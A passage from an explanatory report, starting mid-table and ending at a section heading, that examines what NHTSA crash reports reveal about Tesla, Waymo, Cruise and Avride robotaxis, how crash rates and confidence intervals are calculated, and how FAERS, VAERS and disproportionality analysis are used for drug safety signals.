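| July 2025 | SUV, 2 mph, injury with hospital treatment | The car was creeping forward while giving way, and an SUV hit it from behind |
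| September 2025 | Fixed object, 6 mph | The car turned into a parking lot and hit a metal chain |
| November 2025 | Motor scooter, 0 mph | The car was waiting at a red light when the rider bumped into it |
| December 2025 | Fixed object, 17 mph | Uneven pavement punctured a tire, which touched a curb as the car pulled over |
| January 2026 | Fixed object, 9 mph | A remote operator drove the car into a construction barricade |

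The speed field showed that six of the 17 cars were stationary when something hit them. Even with the redactions, a careful reader could have worked out that Tesla's software was unlikely to be to blame for those six crashes. But the crashes into the fence, the chain and the barricade all appeared as an automated car hitting a fixed object at low speed. Readers could not use the fields to tell them apart or to see that a human was driving in two of them.

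Electrek had suspected that Tesla's system was not at fault in most of the crashes, and it thinks the narratives proved this. That is right if the two remote-operator crashes count as human error. But Electrek slightly overstated the case when it later said that most of the crashes were rear-endings and sideswipes by inattentive drivers. Other road users, including a pedicab and the scooter, ran into the Tesla in eight of the 17 crashes. In another eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, six times while driving itself and twice while a remote operator was driving. The remaining crash involved a dog, which ran off.

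Electrek's account matches copies of NHTSA's records on the website Platform Aeronaut. *Report 13781-14043* gives the same month, speed and account of the remote operator taking over before the January barricade crash. *Report 13781-11687* matches its account of the September crash with the chain, and copies of five other reports also match. Each copy states that the new version only removes redactions and does not materially change the facts.

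The copy of the barricade report also lists the automated system as "Verified Engaged", although a person was driving when the car crashed. This may be correct under the order if the system had been on within the 30 seconds before the crash. A researcher counting crashes by that field alone would attribute this one to the software.

In May 2026, another remote operator crashed a Tesla robotaxi, in Houston, and Tesla's report marked the driver as remote for the first time. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), the operator was trying to get the car out of a dead-end road and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) counted five crashes by remote operators among 43 involving Tesla's robotaxis by late November. Two of the five could be identified only from their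 narratives. Motorhead is a newsletter critical of Tesla, but its count is consistent with Electrek's earlier one.

These crashes don't show how risky remote driving is. Crash reports leave out interventions that went well, so every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, which Electrek found notable. Tesla also doesn't disclose how often its operators take over. The narratives show that Tesla's operators sometimes drive the cars, while Waymo told a senator in February 2026 that it had never used remote driving. Motorhead found no crash under a remote driver among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

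A public narrative can also reveal mistakes in the rest of a report. According to the narrative of one Austin crash, a Tesla had come to a stop when an SUV reversed into its front, but the field for the Tesla's movement reads "Backing". The two accounts can't both be right, and nobody outside the company and NHTSA could have noticed the contradiction while the narratives were redacted.

NHTSA already had the full text, so only the public learned anything new from the release. The release also made Tesla look less at fault, so the claim of financial harm is harder to believe, at least for these 17 reports.

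### Matching redacted reports to fatal crashes

Tesla has not done the same for its Level 2 systems. Electrek calculates that the company redacts 99.9 percent of the crash narratives for these systems, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Electrek has therefore been matching Tesla's reports with fatal crashes covered in local news.

In Moraine, Ohio, a car killed a motorcyclist, and news stories described the car only as a sedan. A report to NHTSA listed a fatal collision between a Tesla Model X and a motorcycle in the same city and month. Tesla logged the crash at 00:09 UTC, or 8:09 p.m. in Ohio, and police put it at about 8:15 p.m. Electrek found no other fatal motorcycle crash in Moraine that month and concluded that the two accounts described the same crash.

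By October 15, 2026, the site had listed nine fatal crashes matched in this way. In the ninth, a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed the driver of an oncoming SUV. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, and press coverage did not mention driver assistance. But Tesla's report lists driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported another three.

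The matching is convincing where the place, vehicle, time and death all agree. But because of the 30-second rule, a match doesn't show that the system was still steering at impact. It also doesn't show whether the driver was using Autopilot or FSD, because Tesla redacts the version. Electrek sometimes infers FSD from the manoeuvre, such as a turn at an intersection. This is plausible, but the manoeuvre doesn't prove that FSD was in use.

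Two of the matches may be more useful together. In each, one in Florida and one in Arizona, a Tesla Model 3 was stopped in a live highway lane when another vehicle hit it from behind and killed its driver. Florida troopers could not explain why the car there had stopped, and Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged in both cases. Together, the crashes are a signal, meaning a pattern that suggests a possible hazard but still has to be tested with other data. The obvious data to use are Tesla's videos and vehicle logs, which the public doesn't have.

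### What NHTSA found in the reports

NHTSA analysts have made the broadest use of the reports. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek 2026), they assigned a crash type to each of 1,493 ADS crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 after reading the narratives and coded fields. Among the 1,437 crashes of cars and other light vehicles, 31 percent were rear-end collisions and 21 percent were sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction. Another 20 percent were mostly backing collisions. The automated vehicle was the one struck in 97 percent of the rear-end collisions and 94 percent of those sideswipes. It was stationary in about 60 percent of all crashes with the system engaged.

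This confirms on a much larger scale what researchers had seen in California's first 26 collision reports, that other drivers tend to hit self-driving cars from behind. It fits less well with the explanation that the cars brake unexpectedly, because 78 percent of the driverless cars hit from behind had already stopped and only 9 percent were slowing down. Some of the stopped cars may have stopped abruptly or in odd places, though, so the figures don't rule it out.

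The review also found hazards that crash counts don't show. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) quotes reports of riders opening doors into passing traffic. Of the driverless cars struck in same-direction sideswipes, 24 percent were picking up passengers. Other cars ran into hanging chains, debris and automatic gate arms. Tesla's Austin crash with a chain was therefore a known type of problem, although readers could not have recognised it as one before May 2026.

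Tesla's figures are not directly comparable with these results. Six of its 17 cars, or 35 percent, were stationary, against about 60 percent in the review. But nearly all the crashes in the review happened when companies had to report every minor bump from behind, and all of Tesla's happened after the $1,000 threshold took effect. The threshold removes those minor crashes, which would raise Tesla's percentage. Tesla's sample is also very small. Espeland's presentation states that it makes only descriptive claims, not safety claims, and anyone reusing the figures should apply the same caution.

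The reports led more directly to action against Avride, which runs robotaxis on Uber's platform in Dallas. NHTSA opened an investigation on May 6, 2026. Its opening document, *ODI Resume* (2026), cites crash reports filed under the order as the reason. It lists 16 crashes, one with an alleged minor injury. The agency watched video of each crash and saw Avride's cars change lanes into other vehicles, fail to slow for traffic ahead and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. Every car had an operator in the driver's seat.

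Avride filed a recall in August covering 223 systems. Its account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), says that the software could move a car sideways without leaving enough room for a vehicle in the next lane, sometimes too suddenly for the operator to react. (Avride says that NHTSA's investigation began with 21 incidents, while the agency's document gives 16. Neither explains the difference.)

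Between January and March, Avride released the updates that solved the problem. It finished installing them on April 27, nine days before NHTSA opened its case, so the investigation did not produce the main fix. After the case opened, Avride formally admitted a defect and added a warning for operators. The recall covers only the sideways movements, not the failures to slow down or the collisions with stationary objects that NHTSA had described.

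The crash reports that alerted NHTSA were public, but the agency also had the videos and could demand answers. When Avride reviewed the incidents for NHTSA, it also used disengagement data and its own records of near misses. So near-miss records helped to identify a defect within three months of NHTSA refusing to collect such records routinely.

Some dangerous driving never appears in crash reports because it doesn't cause a crash. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into many incidents in which Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses with their red lights flashing or stop arms out. A month earlier, it had begun to assess a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The evidence was three links to videos, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on that petition. Bystander videos can be more useful than a national crash database for identifying this kind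 of hazard.

### Cruise's incomplete report

A company can also file on time, publish a narrative and still leave out the most important fact. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first report to NHTSA, filed the next day, described the collision but not the dragging.

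The robotaxi's own video showed the dragging that the report had left out. Outsiders did not discover the omission from the public file, and could hardly have done so, because the report gave a coherent account of a crash that another driver had started. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging at their first meeting and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this and said it had played the full video. On October 24, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the dragging became public.

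In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty for failing to report the crash fully. That November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted to filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. The current order allows civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise's civil penalty was around 1 percent of that maximum. Losing its California permits hurt Cruise far more. The company halted its driverless service nationwide within days, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

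## Turning crash reports into crash rates

NHTSA's crash files contain no mileage, so outsiders who want to calculate a crash rate have to find the mileage elsewhere. Waymo publishes its own, most other robotaxi companies publish little or none, and the only figure for Tesla's robotaxis is a journalist's estimate.

### Rates and small numbers

A crash rate is the number of crashes, N, divided by the miles driven in millions, M:

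rate = N / M

Journalists often invert the crash rate and report miles per crash, which makes differences harder to judge. Waymo gives an example on its safety data page. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves a fleet's crash rate, but the same 250,000-mile gain from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by only a quarter.

Crashes are partly a matter of luck, so a fleet with a constant level of risk will still have good and bad months. Researchers usually treat the count as following a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare and independent events occur. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for the rate is then:

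lower limit = χ²(0.025; 2N) / 2M

upper limit = χ²(0.975; 2N + 2) / 2M

Here χ²(p; d) is the value that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom stays below with probability p, which any spreadsheet can calculate. The relative width of the interval depends only on the number of crashes. With 100 crashes, the limits correspond to 81 and 122. With four crashes, they correspond to 1.1 and 10.2, so the true rate could be about a quarter of the calculated rate or more than double it.

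### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

*Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (Bloomberg Law, February 2026) took its count from the federal files. The trade site EVXL divided an estimated 800,000 miles by the 14 crashes and got one crash per 57,000 miles. Its headline was *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers*, but only the crash count came from Tesla. Electrek had extrapolated the mileage from Tesla's results for the last quarter of 2025, and Tesla had not confirmed it.

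Fourteen crashes in 0.8 million miles is a rate of 17.5 per million miles, with a confidence interval of 9.6 to 29.4. That interval is equivalent to one crash every 34,000 to 105,000 miles.

The crashes and the miles also have to cover the same period. The crash reports ran into January 2026, but EVXL does not say when its mileage estimate ends. The fleet averaged roughly 110,000 miles a month, so a two-week mismatch would change the rate by about 7 percent. The count also omitted the January crash in which a remote operator drove into a construction barricade. It is not among the five crashes then on file for December and January, which EVXL describes. Adding it raises the rate to 18.8 per million. Both corrections are small compared with the confidence interval.

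Leaving out crashes in which something hit a stationary Tesla makes a bigger difference. Six of the 17 crashes whose narratives Tesla released in May 2026 were of this kind. The February count included only 14 of the 17, so between three and six of those 14 involved a stationary car. That leaves 8 to 11 crashes, or 10 to 14 per million miles. But the usual human benchmarks include crashes in which a stationary car was hit, such as while waiting at a red light, so a fair comparison has to leave them out for humans too.

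The claims that Tesla's robotaxis crash four times and eight times as often as humans are based on the same 14 crashes and differ only in the benchmark. The first three benchmarks below are EVXL's. The fourth uses national figures from Waymo's page, and the fifth comes from an IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026).

| Human benchmark | Miles per event | Expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 crashes as a multiple |
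|---|---|---|---|
| US collisions, including unreported ones | 200,000 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Tesla drivers' collisions, including minor ones | 229,000 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| US police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| US vehicles in police-reported crashes | 304,000 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Austin vehicles in police-reported crashes, without freeways | 287,000 | 2.8 | 5.0 |

The "eight times" claim mistakenly compares a count of Tesla vehicles in crashes with a benchmark that counts crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100. Counting vehicles in the benchmark as well is enough alone to lower the multiple from almost nine to about five.

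Even five is too high, because police benchmarks leave out minor collisions that Tesla has to report. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 22 percent of robotaxi crashes would possibly have been reported to the police. If that share applied to Tesla, three of its 14 crashes would count, and its rate would be 3.8 per million miles, with an interval of 0.8 to 11, against 3.5 for Austin's drivers. Tesla's real share is probably higher, since the study's crashes happened before NHTSA introduced its $1,000 damage threshold. The narratives are now public, so a reader could judge each crash individually.

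The "four times" claim is better because its benchmark includes minor collisions. Its interval runs from 2.2 to 6.7, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, though the two counts come from different reporting systems. The robotaxis also had safety monitors, and the software might have done worse without them. EVXL's further claim that the crash rate had stopped improving is much weaker, because it rests on five crashes in six weeks, when the fleet was growing and nobody outside Tesla knew its monthly mileage.

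### How Waymo calculates its rates

Waymo's researchers have published comparisons with human drivers since 2023, when *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues) covered the first 7.1 million driverless miles. Waymo's page now covers 271.3 million miles, through June 2026.

The crash counts come from the reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA. The company publishes the report numbers behind each statistic, so anyone can look up the reports in the federal files. It divides the counts by its mileage, which it publishes voluntarily for each city.

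Waymo calculates the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and traffic mileage in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so a citywide average would be too low a benchmark for a taxi fleet that drives mostly downtown.

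| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The figure for crashes with any injury includes a correction for crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes don't reach the police, so the correction divides the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction would fall from 82 to about 74 percent. The figures for the other three outcomes have no correction, which probably understates Waymo's advantage on them.

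An obvious objection is that Waymo's staff chose the methods and that outsiders can check its crashes but not its mileage. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims instead of police records over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Against drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference. This is good evidence from a different kind of record, but it is not independent of Waymo.

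### What independent researchers found

The best outside test is the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, which covers July 2021 to December 2024. They reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, because companies had filed updates and two companies sometimes reported the same crash. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads or under manual driving, or that were not really crashes. They read the narratives of the remaining 736 to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it.

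This judgement matters a lot. The table uses their counts for driverless Waymos, which drove about 50 million miles. It compares each crash rate with the rate for human drivers in the same areas, which is 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Which Waymo crashes count | Crashes | Per million miles | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
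| "Yes" or "maybe" police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Teoh and colleagues used the middle row, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent lower. Someone who skipped the narratives and divided the total number of reports by the mileage would have concluded that Waymo was far more dangerous than human drivers.

To check their coding, they looked at whether the federal record mentioned the police. It did for 68 percent of the crashes they coded "yes", 42 percent of the "maybes" and 16 percent of the "nos". Those shares add up to about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted as possibly reportable. This suggests that they undercounted, though they read the shares as a sign that they overcounted if anything. If the same shares held for driverless Waymos, about 83 crashes would count and the reduction would be 59 percent.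 Police may attend robotaxi crashes that they would otherwise ignore, so 59 percent is probably too low, but even that would be a large advantage for Waymo.

Some of the breakdowns are based on very few crashes. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher than that of human drivers, but it had only two crashes in 555,000 miles, and the confidence interval for its rate runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the whole study. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 over the same distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about a third of the time.

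The study also helps explain why rear-end crashes made up such a large share of California's collision reports. Per mile, other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40 percent less often than they hit human-driven cars. The confidence interval just includes the possibility of no difference, but Waymo's own, larger dataset shows 48 percent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. So Waymo's cars are probably not hit from behind more often than human-driven ones, even if some stop in ways that surprise the driver behind. Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often, though this estimate is based on only two crashes.

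San Francisco is the hardest city to judge. Teoh and colleagues found 35 percent fewer crashes there, a much smaller reduction than elsewhere, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain the difference. The choice of human benchmark is at least as important. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes nearly matches that of Teoh and colleagues in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it is about 4.6 per million miles, compared with their 1.3. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo weighted its benchmark toward the streets where its cars drive.

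Waymo's approach is closer to the right comparison, but its 90 percent reduction in San Francisco injury crashes depends heavily on that weighting. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would still be almost half the lower human rate.

Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. No one was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that 28 percent of the more serious driverless crashes involved an injury, against 66 percent of comparable human crashes, and that empty vehicles accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. Having fewer people in crashes is a benefit, but it doesn't mean the car protects its passengers better. Teoh and colleagues add that the benefit would shrink or reverse if robotaxis put more traffic on the roads.

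These comparisons also count crashes regardless of fault. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes. In the one that was most clearly Waymo's fault, a mechanical failure caused a wheel to come off. On the other hand, the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a self-driving car can beat it and still drive worse than a careful person.

Waymo's results are weak evidence about other companies. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, could also calculate a crash rate for Cruise, because both companies had to report their mileage to the California Public Utilities Commission. In San Francisco, Waymo crashed less often per mile than the human benchmark for ride-hailing, while Cruise crashed much more often. The distances were short, about a million miles for Waymo and three quarters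 of a million for Cruise. Still, the state mileage rule let outsiders see a difference between the two robotaxi fleets that the federal files could not show.

### Studies that do without mileage

Jang compared the mix of crashes instead of their frequency, which doesn't require mileage and so let him include every robotaxi company. He limited the federal files to 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, then compared the driverless ones with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23 to 46 percent as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 19 to 56 percent as large.

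A fleet could have this mix of crash types and still crash ten times as often as human drivers. And because the shares add up to 100%, frequent bumps from behind would make every other type look rare. But the result agrees with Waymo's crash rates, in which intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell the most.

Jang's paper is also useful for the traps it documents in the federal data:

- **Towing.** In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle needed a tow, against 159 in which the other vehicle did. Companies tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, even after light damage. Counting every tow as a sign of severity made backing crashes look ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious backing crashes were left.
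- **Driverless operation.** Waymo enters "None" as the driver, while Cruise always entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only "None" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other.
- **Company narratives.** Jang used a language model to code the narratives. According to the fields for where the vehicles were damaged, the automated vehicle did the striking in 26 crashes, but the model agreed in only seven. Companies write the narratives, and the model tended to adopt their version of events.

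The most quoted result against self-driving cars comes from a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding. As Jang summarises it, they matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in California. These vehicles were less likely than human-driven ones to have an accident in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning.

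The turning result seems to contradict Jang's, but his study covers only driverless cars and separates turns across another vehicle's path from other turns. Abdel-Aty and Ding mixed robotaxis with ordinary cars using driver assistance, so their figures can't be attributed to either. Their data were all crash records, so they don't show how much each group drove at dawn or dusk. A fleet that did much of its driving at those hours would have more crashes then, even if it handled the light well. The dawn and dusk result is therefore worth testing with mileage by time of day. Waymo says it cannot yet adjust its own benchmark for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

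IIHS wants NHTSA to collect mileage by month, place and type of operation, and to bar companies from redacting entire narratives. Its president, David Harkey, says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Reading hundreds of narratives by hand takes so long that the July 2026 study covers data only through 2024, and Waymo has since driven more than four times as many miles as the study covered. NHTSA said in response to similar requests that research is not the main purpose of its order, but that it would consider ways to present the data more helpfully.

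### Why Level 2 reports cannot rank carmakers

For Level 2 driver assistance, mileage is only one of two missing numbers. The number of reports a carmaker files depends on three things:

reports = crashes per mile × miles with the system engaged × share of crashes the carmaker learns about

A robotaxi company monitors its own fleet, so it learns about nearly every crash. NHTSA warns that the share of crashes a manufacturer learns about in privately owned Level 2 cars depends heavily on whether the cars can transmit crash data.

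Suppose drivers of Maker A's cars use the system for 400 million miles and have 200 reportable crashes. The cars have remote data links, so the company learns about 190 of them. Drivers of Maker B's cars use theirs for 50 million miles and have 50 reportable crashes, but the company learns about only 10. Both companies follow the rules and report every crash they know about, so Maker A files 19 times as many reports. Dividing by miles still makes Maker A look worse, with 0.48 reports per million miles to Maker B's 0.20, even though Maker B's cars crash twice as often per mile.

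Tesla publishes crash rates for its Level 2 system, FSD. EVXL, a strong critic of the robotaxis, accepted Tesla's figure of one crash per 6.36 million miles as better than the human baseline. That is about 110 times the distance per crash that EVXL calculated for the robotaxis. Much of the gap must come from different definitions of a crash.

On June 16, 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about these statistics, drawing on a Reuters investigation. Their letter, from Senator Markey's office (2026), makes four criticisms:

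- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category with many milder crashes.
- It compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older and has fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash only if FSD was on within five seconds beforehand, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds.
- It relied on data sent by the car, which may never arrive if a severe crash destroys the equipment.

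The first criticism is the most damaging, because the federal data had a category for airbag crashes that Tesla could have used. The second is also sound, and Swiss Re's comparison with the newest cars shows how to deal with it. The third is weaker, because while a five-second window misses some crashes in which the driver took over from a failing system, a 30-second window includes some that had nothing to do with the system. The fourth means that the worst crashes may be the most likely to go uncounted, though the letter gives no estimate of how many.

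The senators asked NHTSA to say by July 6 whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them. They also asked why the agency lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes, which is an exaggeration, since most fields stay public.

In their letter, the senators urge NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, fleet sizes and the methods behind any public safety claim. Three weeks earlier, NHTSA had refused to collect mileage. The senators counter that companies already use safety comparisons to sell cars, while the regulator lacks the data to check them.

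Mileage would give outsiders most of what they still need to calculate crash rates for robotaxis, but for Level 2 systems they would also need to know how many crashes each carmaker misses. The federal reports list how the company learned of each crash, so a researcher could compare only crashes that companies learned of through the police. This would reduce the advantage of carmakers whose cars send no data, but it would leave fewer crashes to count and would still depend on the police or the driver mentioning that the system was on.

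## Drug and vaccine adverse event reports

Drug safety databases don't record how many people took a medicine, and most people who suffer a side effect never report it. This makes rates harder to calculate than for robotaxis, where researchers who lack a fleet's mileage can sometimes get it from the company or a state agency. Since the 1990s, specialists have worked around the problem by comparing reports with other reports. Anyone with a spreadsheet can do the arithmetic, and outsiders have used it to find real hazards but also to publish hundreds of nearly worthless papers.

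### Who has to report and who may

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medicines in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Reporting is voluntary for patients, consumers and health professionals but mandatory for manufacturers, as *A Feasibility Assessment of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System* explains. Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) is therefore only partly right to describe FAERS as voluntary. However, a manufacturer can only report what it hears, often from a doctor or patient who chose to contact it. Many of the mandatory records therefore also begin as spontaneous reports, which people send because they suspect that a product caused harm, and which involve no systematic count of the product's users.

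Vaccines have their own database, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Vaccine manufacturers must report every adverse event they learn of. Under a 1986 law, health professionals must report certain events that occur within a set time after certain vaccines, and anyone else may report any event. Professionals who gave COVID-19 vaccines under emergency authorisation faced stricter rules and had to report deaths and other serious events afterwards, whether or not they thought the vaccine was the cause.

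On March 11, 2026, FAERS contained 32.8 million reports, of which 2.9 million listed death as an outcome (Lakhan, 2026, *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*). These reports don't show that medicines killed 2.9 million people, because many people who take medicines are already seriously ill, a reporter needs only to suspect that a medicine was responsible, and the same death can appear in more than one report. Nearly 39 percent of all reports don't give the patient's age.

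Neither database can show how often a product causes harm, because each contains an unknown fraction of the cases and no count of the people exposed. *Observational suspected adverse drug reaction profiles of fluoro-pharmaceuticals* cites a systematic review that put median underreporting at 94 percent. Reporting varies with how new a drug is, how serious the reaction is and how much attention the drug gets, so researchers can't correct the counts by multiplying them all by about 17, the factor implied by that median.

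The same study shows why exposure data alone wouldn't solve the problem. It divided reports from the Yellow Card scheme, the British counterpart of FAERS, by the number of items prescribed. Ticagrelor, which prevents blood clots, had 97.2 suspected reactions per million items, while the antidepressant fluoxetine had 37.3. But ticagrelor is decades newer, and doctors tend to report more about a drug in its first years on the market, so it may be no more hazardous than fluoxetine.

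### Comparing reports with other reports

Disproportionality analysis avoids the missing number of users by asking a different question. Does an event make up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all other drugs? Here is a hypothetical database with 101,000 reports:

| | Liver failure | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
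| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 3% ÷ 1% = 3.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead, and gives nearly the same answer when the event is rare:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = 2,970,000 / 970,000 ≈ 3.1

Liver failure makes up three times as large a share of reports about Drug X as of reports about other drugs, but this doesn't mean that Drug X triples anyone's risk of liver failure. Suppose the manufacturer changes the pill's coating and patients stop complaining of nausea, so reports of other problems with the drug fall from 970 to 485. The PRR almost doubles, from 3 to 5.8, because the same 30 cases of liver failure are now a larger share of a smaller total.

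Stimulated reporting can produce the same result. Suppose that a newspaper story about Drug X doubles the number of liver failure reports from 30 to 60, and nothing else changes:

PRR = (60 / 1,030) ÷ 1% ≈ 5.8

The newspaper story did not raise any patient's risk, but the 95 percent confidence interval around the PRR moved from 2.1–4.3 to 4.5–7.5. The publicity made the result less accurate but more convincing by the usual statistical standard, because a confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for the effect of publicity on reporting.

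Publicity about one drug can hide a real problem with another, an effect specialists call masking. If lawyers advertise for people who had liver failure after taking Drug Y, and 3,000 extra reports arrive, c rises from 1,000 to 4,000. Liver failure then makes up 3.9 percent of reports about all other drugs, and the PRR for Drug X falls to 0.8.

Small numbers cause trouble of their own. Many methods compare the observed count with the count that one would expect if the drug and the event had nothing to do with each other:

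expected = (reports about the drug × reports of the event) / all reports

For Drug X, this is 1,000 × 1,030 / 101,000, or about 10.2 reports, against 30 observed. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) explains that many methods treat the observed count as a Poisson variable, as researchers do with crashes, and estimate how far its average exceeds the expected count. A single report can produce a huge ratio if the expected count is tiny. The information component, a common measure, reduces this effect by adding a half to both numbers:

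IC = log₂ [(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

With one report observed and 0.03 expected, the ratio of observed to expected reports is 33. Adding 0.5 to both numbers lowers the ratio to 2.8, and the interval around it is so wide that an analyst would not count it as a signal.

### Publicity, age and other false leads

Those last figures are real and describe reports of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, up to 1998. In 1999, the database received 42 such reports, when 0.4 were expected. In *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) attribute the jump to a fraudulent, since-retracted paper that claimed a link, and to the media attention that followed. Reports of autism also rose for other vaccines, though none of them causes it.

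Fusaroli and his colleagues specialise in this kind of analysis, and several of them work at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. They ran crude calculations on nearly 40 million VigiBase reports and then looked for explanations of the results. The table shows the numbers of observed and expected reports.

| Drug and event | All reports | Closer comparison | What the crude figure missed |
|---|---|---|---|
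| Polio vaccine and slow growth | 36 against 11 | 34 against 31, ages 28 days to 2 years | The vaccine goes to children at the age when slow growth tends to appear |
| Insulin and stroke | 167 against 114 | 81 against 166, in reports that list diabetes | Diabetes itself raises the risk of stroke |
| Hydrochlorothiazide and cough | 512 against 455 | 322 against 331, without ACE inhibitors | Doctors often prescribe it with ACE inhibitors, which cause coughs |
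| Finasteride and breast cancer | 59 against 47 | 47 against 1, in men | Mostly men take it, and they seldom get breast cancer |
| Ceftriaxone and hepatitis | 297 against 350 | 58 against 34, ages 75 to 86 | Reports were disproportionate only among older patients |

A closer look removes the first three associations and reveals the last two. The label for ceftriaxone, an antibiotic, now lists hepatitis. The evidence on finasteride is less clear, because registry studies of breast cancer in men who take it have conflicting results.

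Masking also happens in practice. Statins can cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle, and account for 43 percent of all reports of it in VigiBase. The antidepressant venlafaxine showed no disproportionate reporting of rhabdomyolysis until 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports, the disproportionate reporting was visible by 2003, with 14 reports against 6 expected.

An analyst can correct for age or other drugs only if the reports mention them. More than a third of FAERS reports don't give the patient's age, so an analyst comparing age groups has to drop those reports or guess the ages. Dividing the reports into groups also leaves fewer cases in each. Fusaroli and colleagues therefore want disproportionality to support clinical judgement about a possible side effect rather than decide the question, so someone still has to read the cases.

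### What outsiders found in the drug reports

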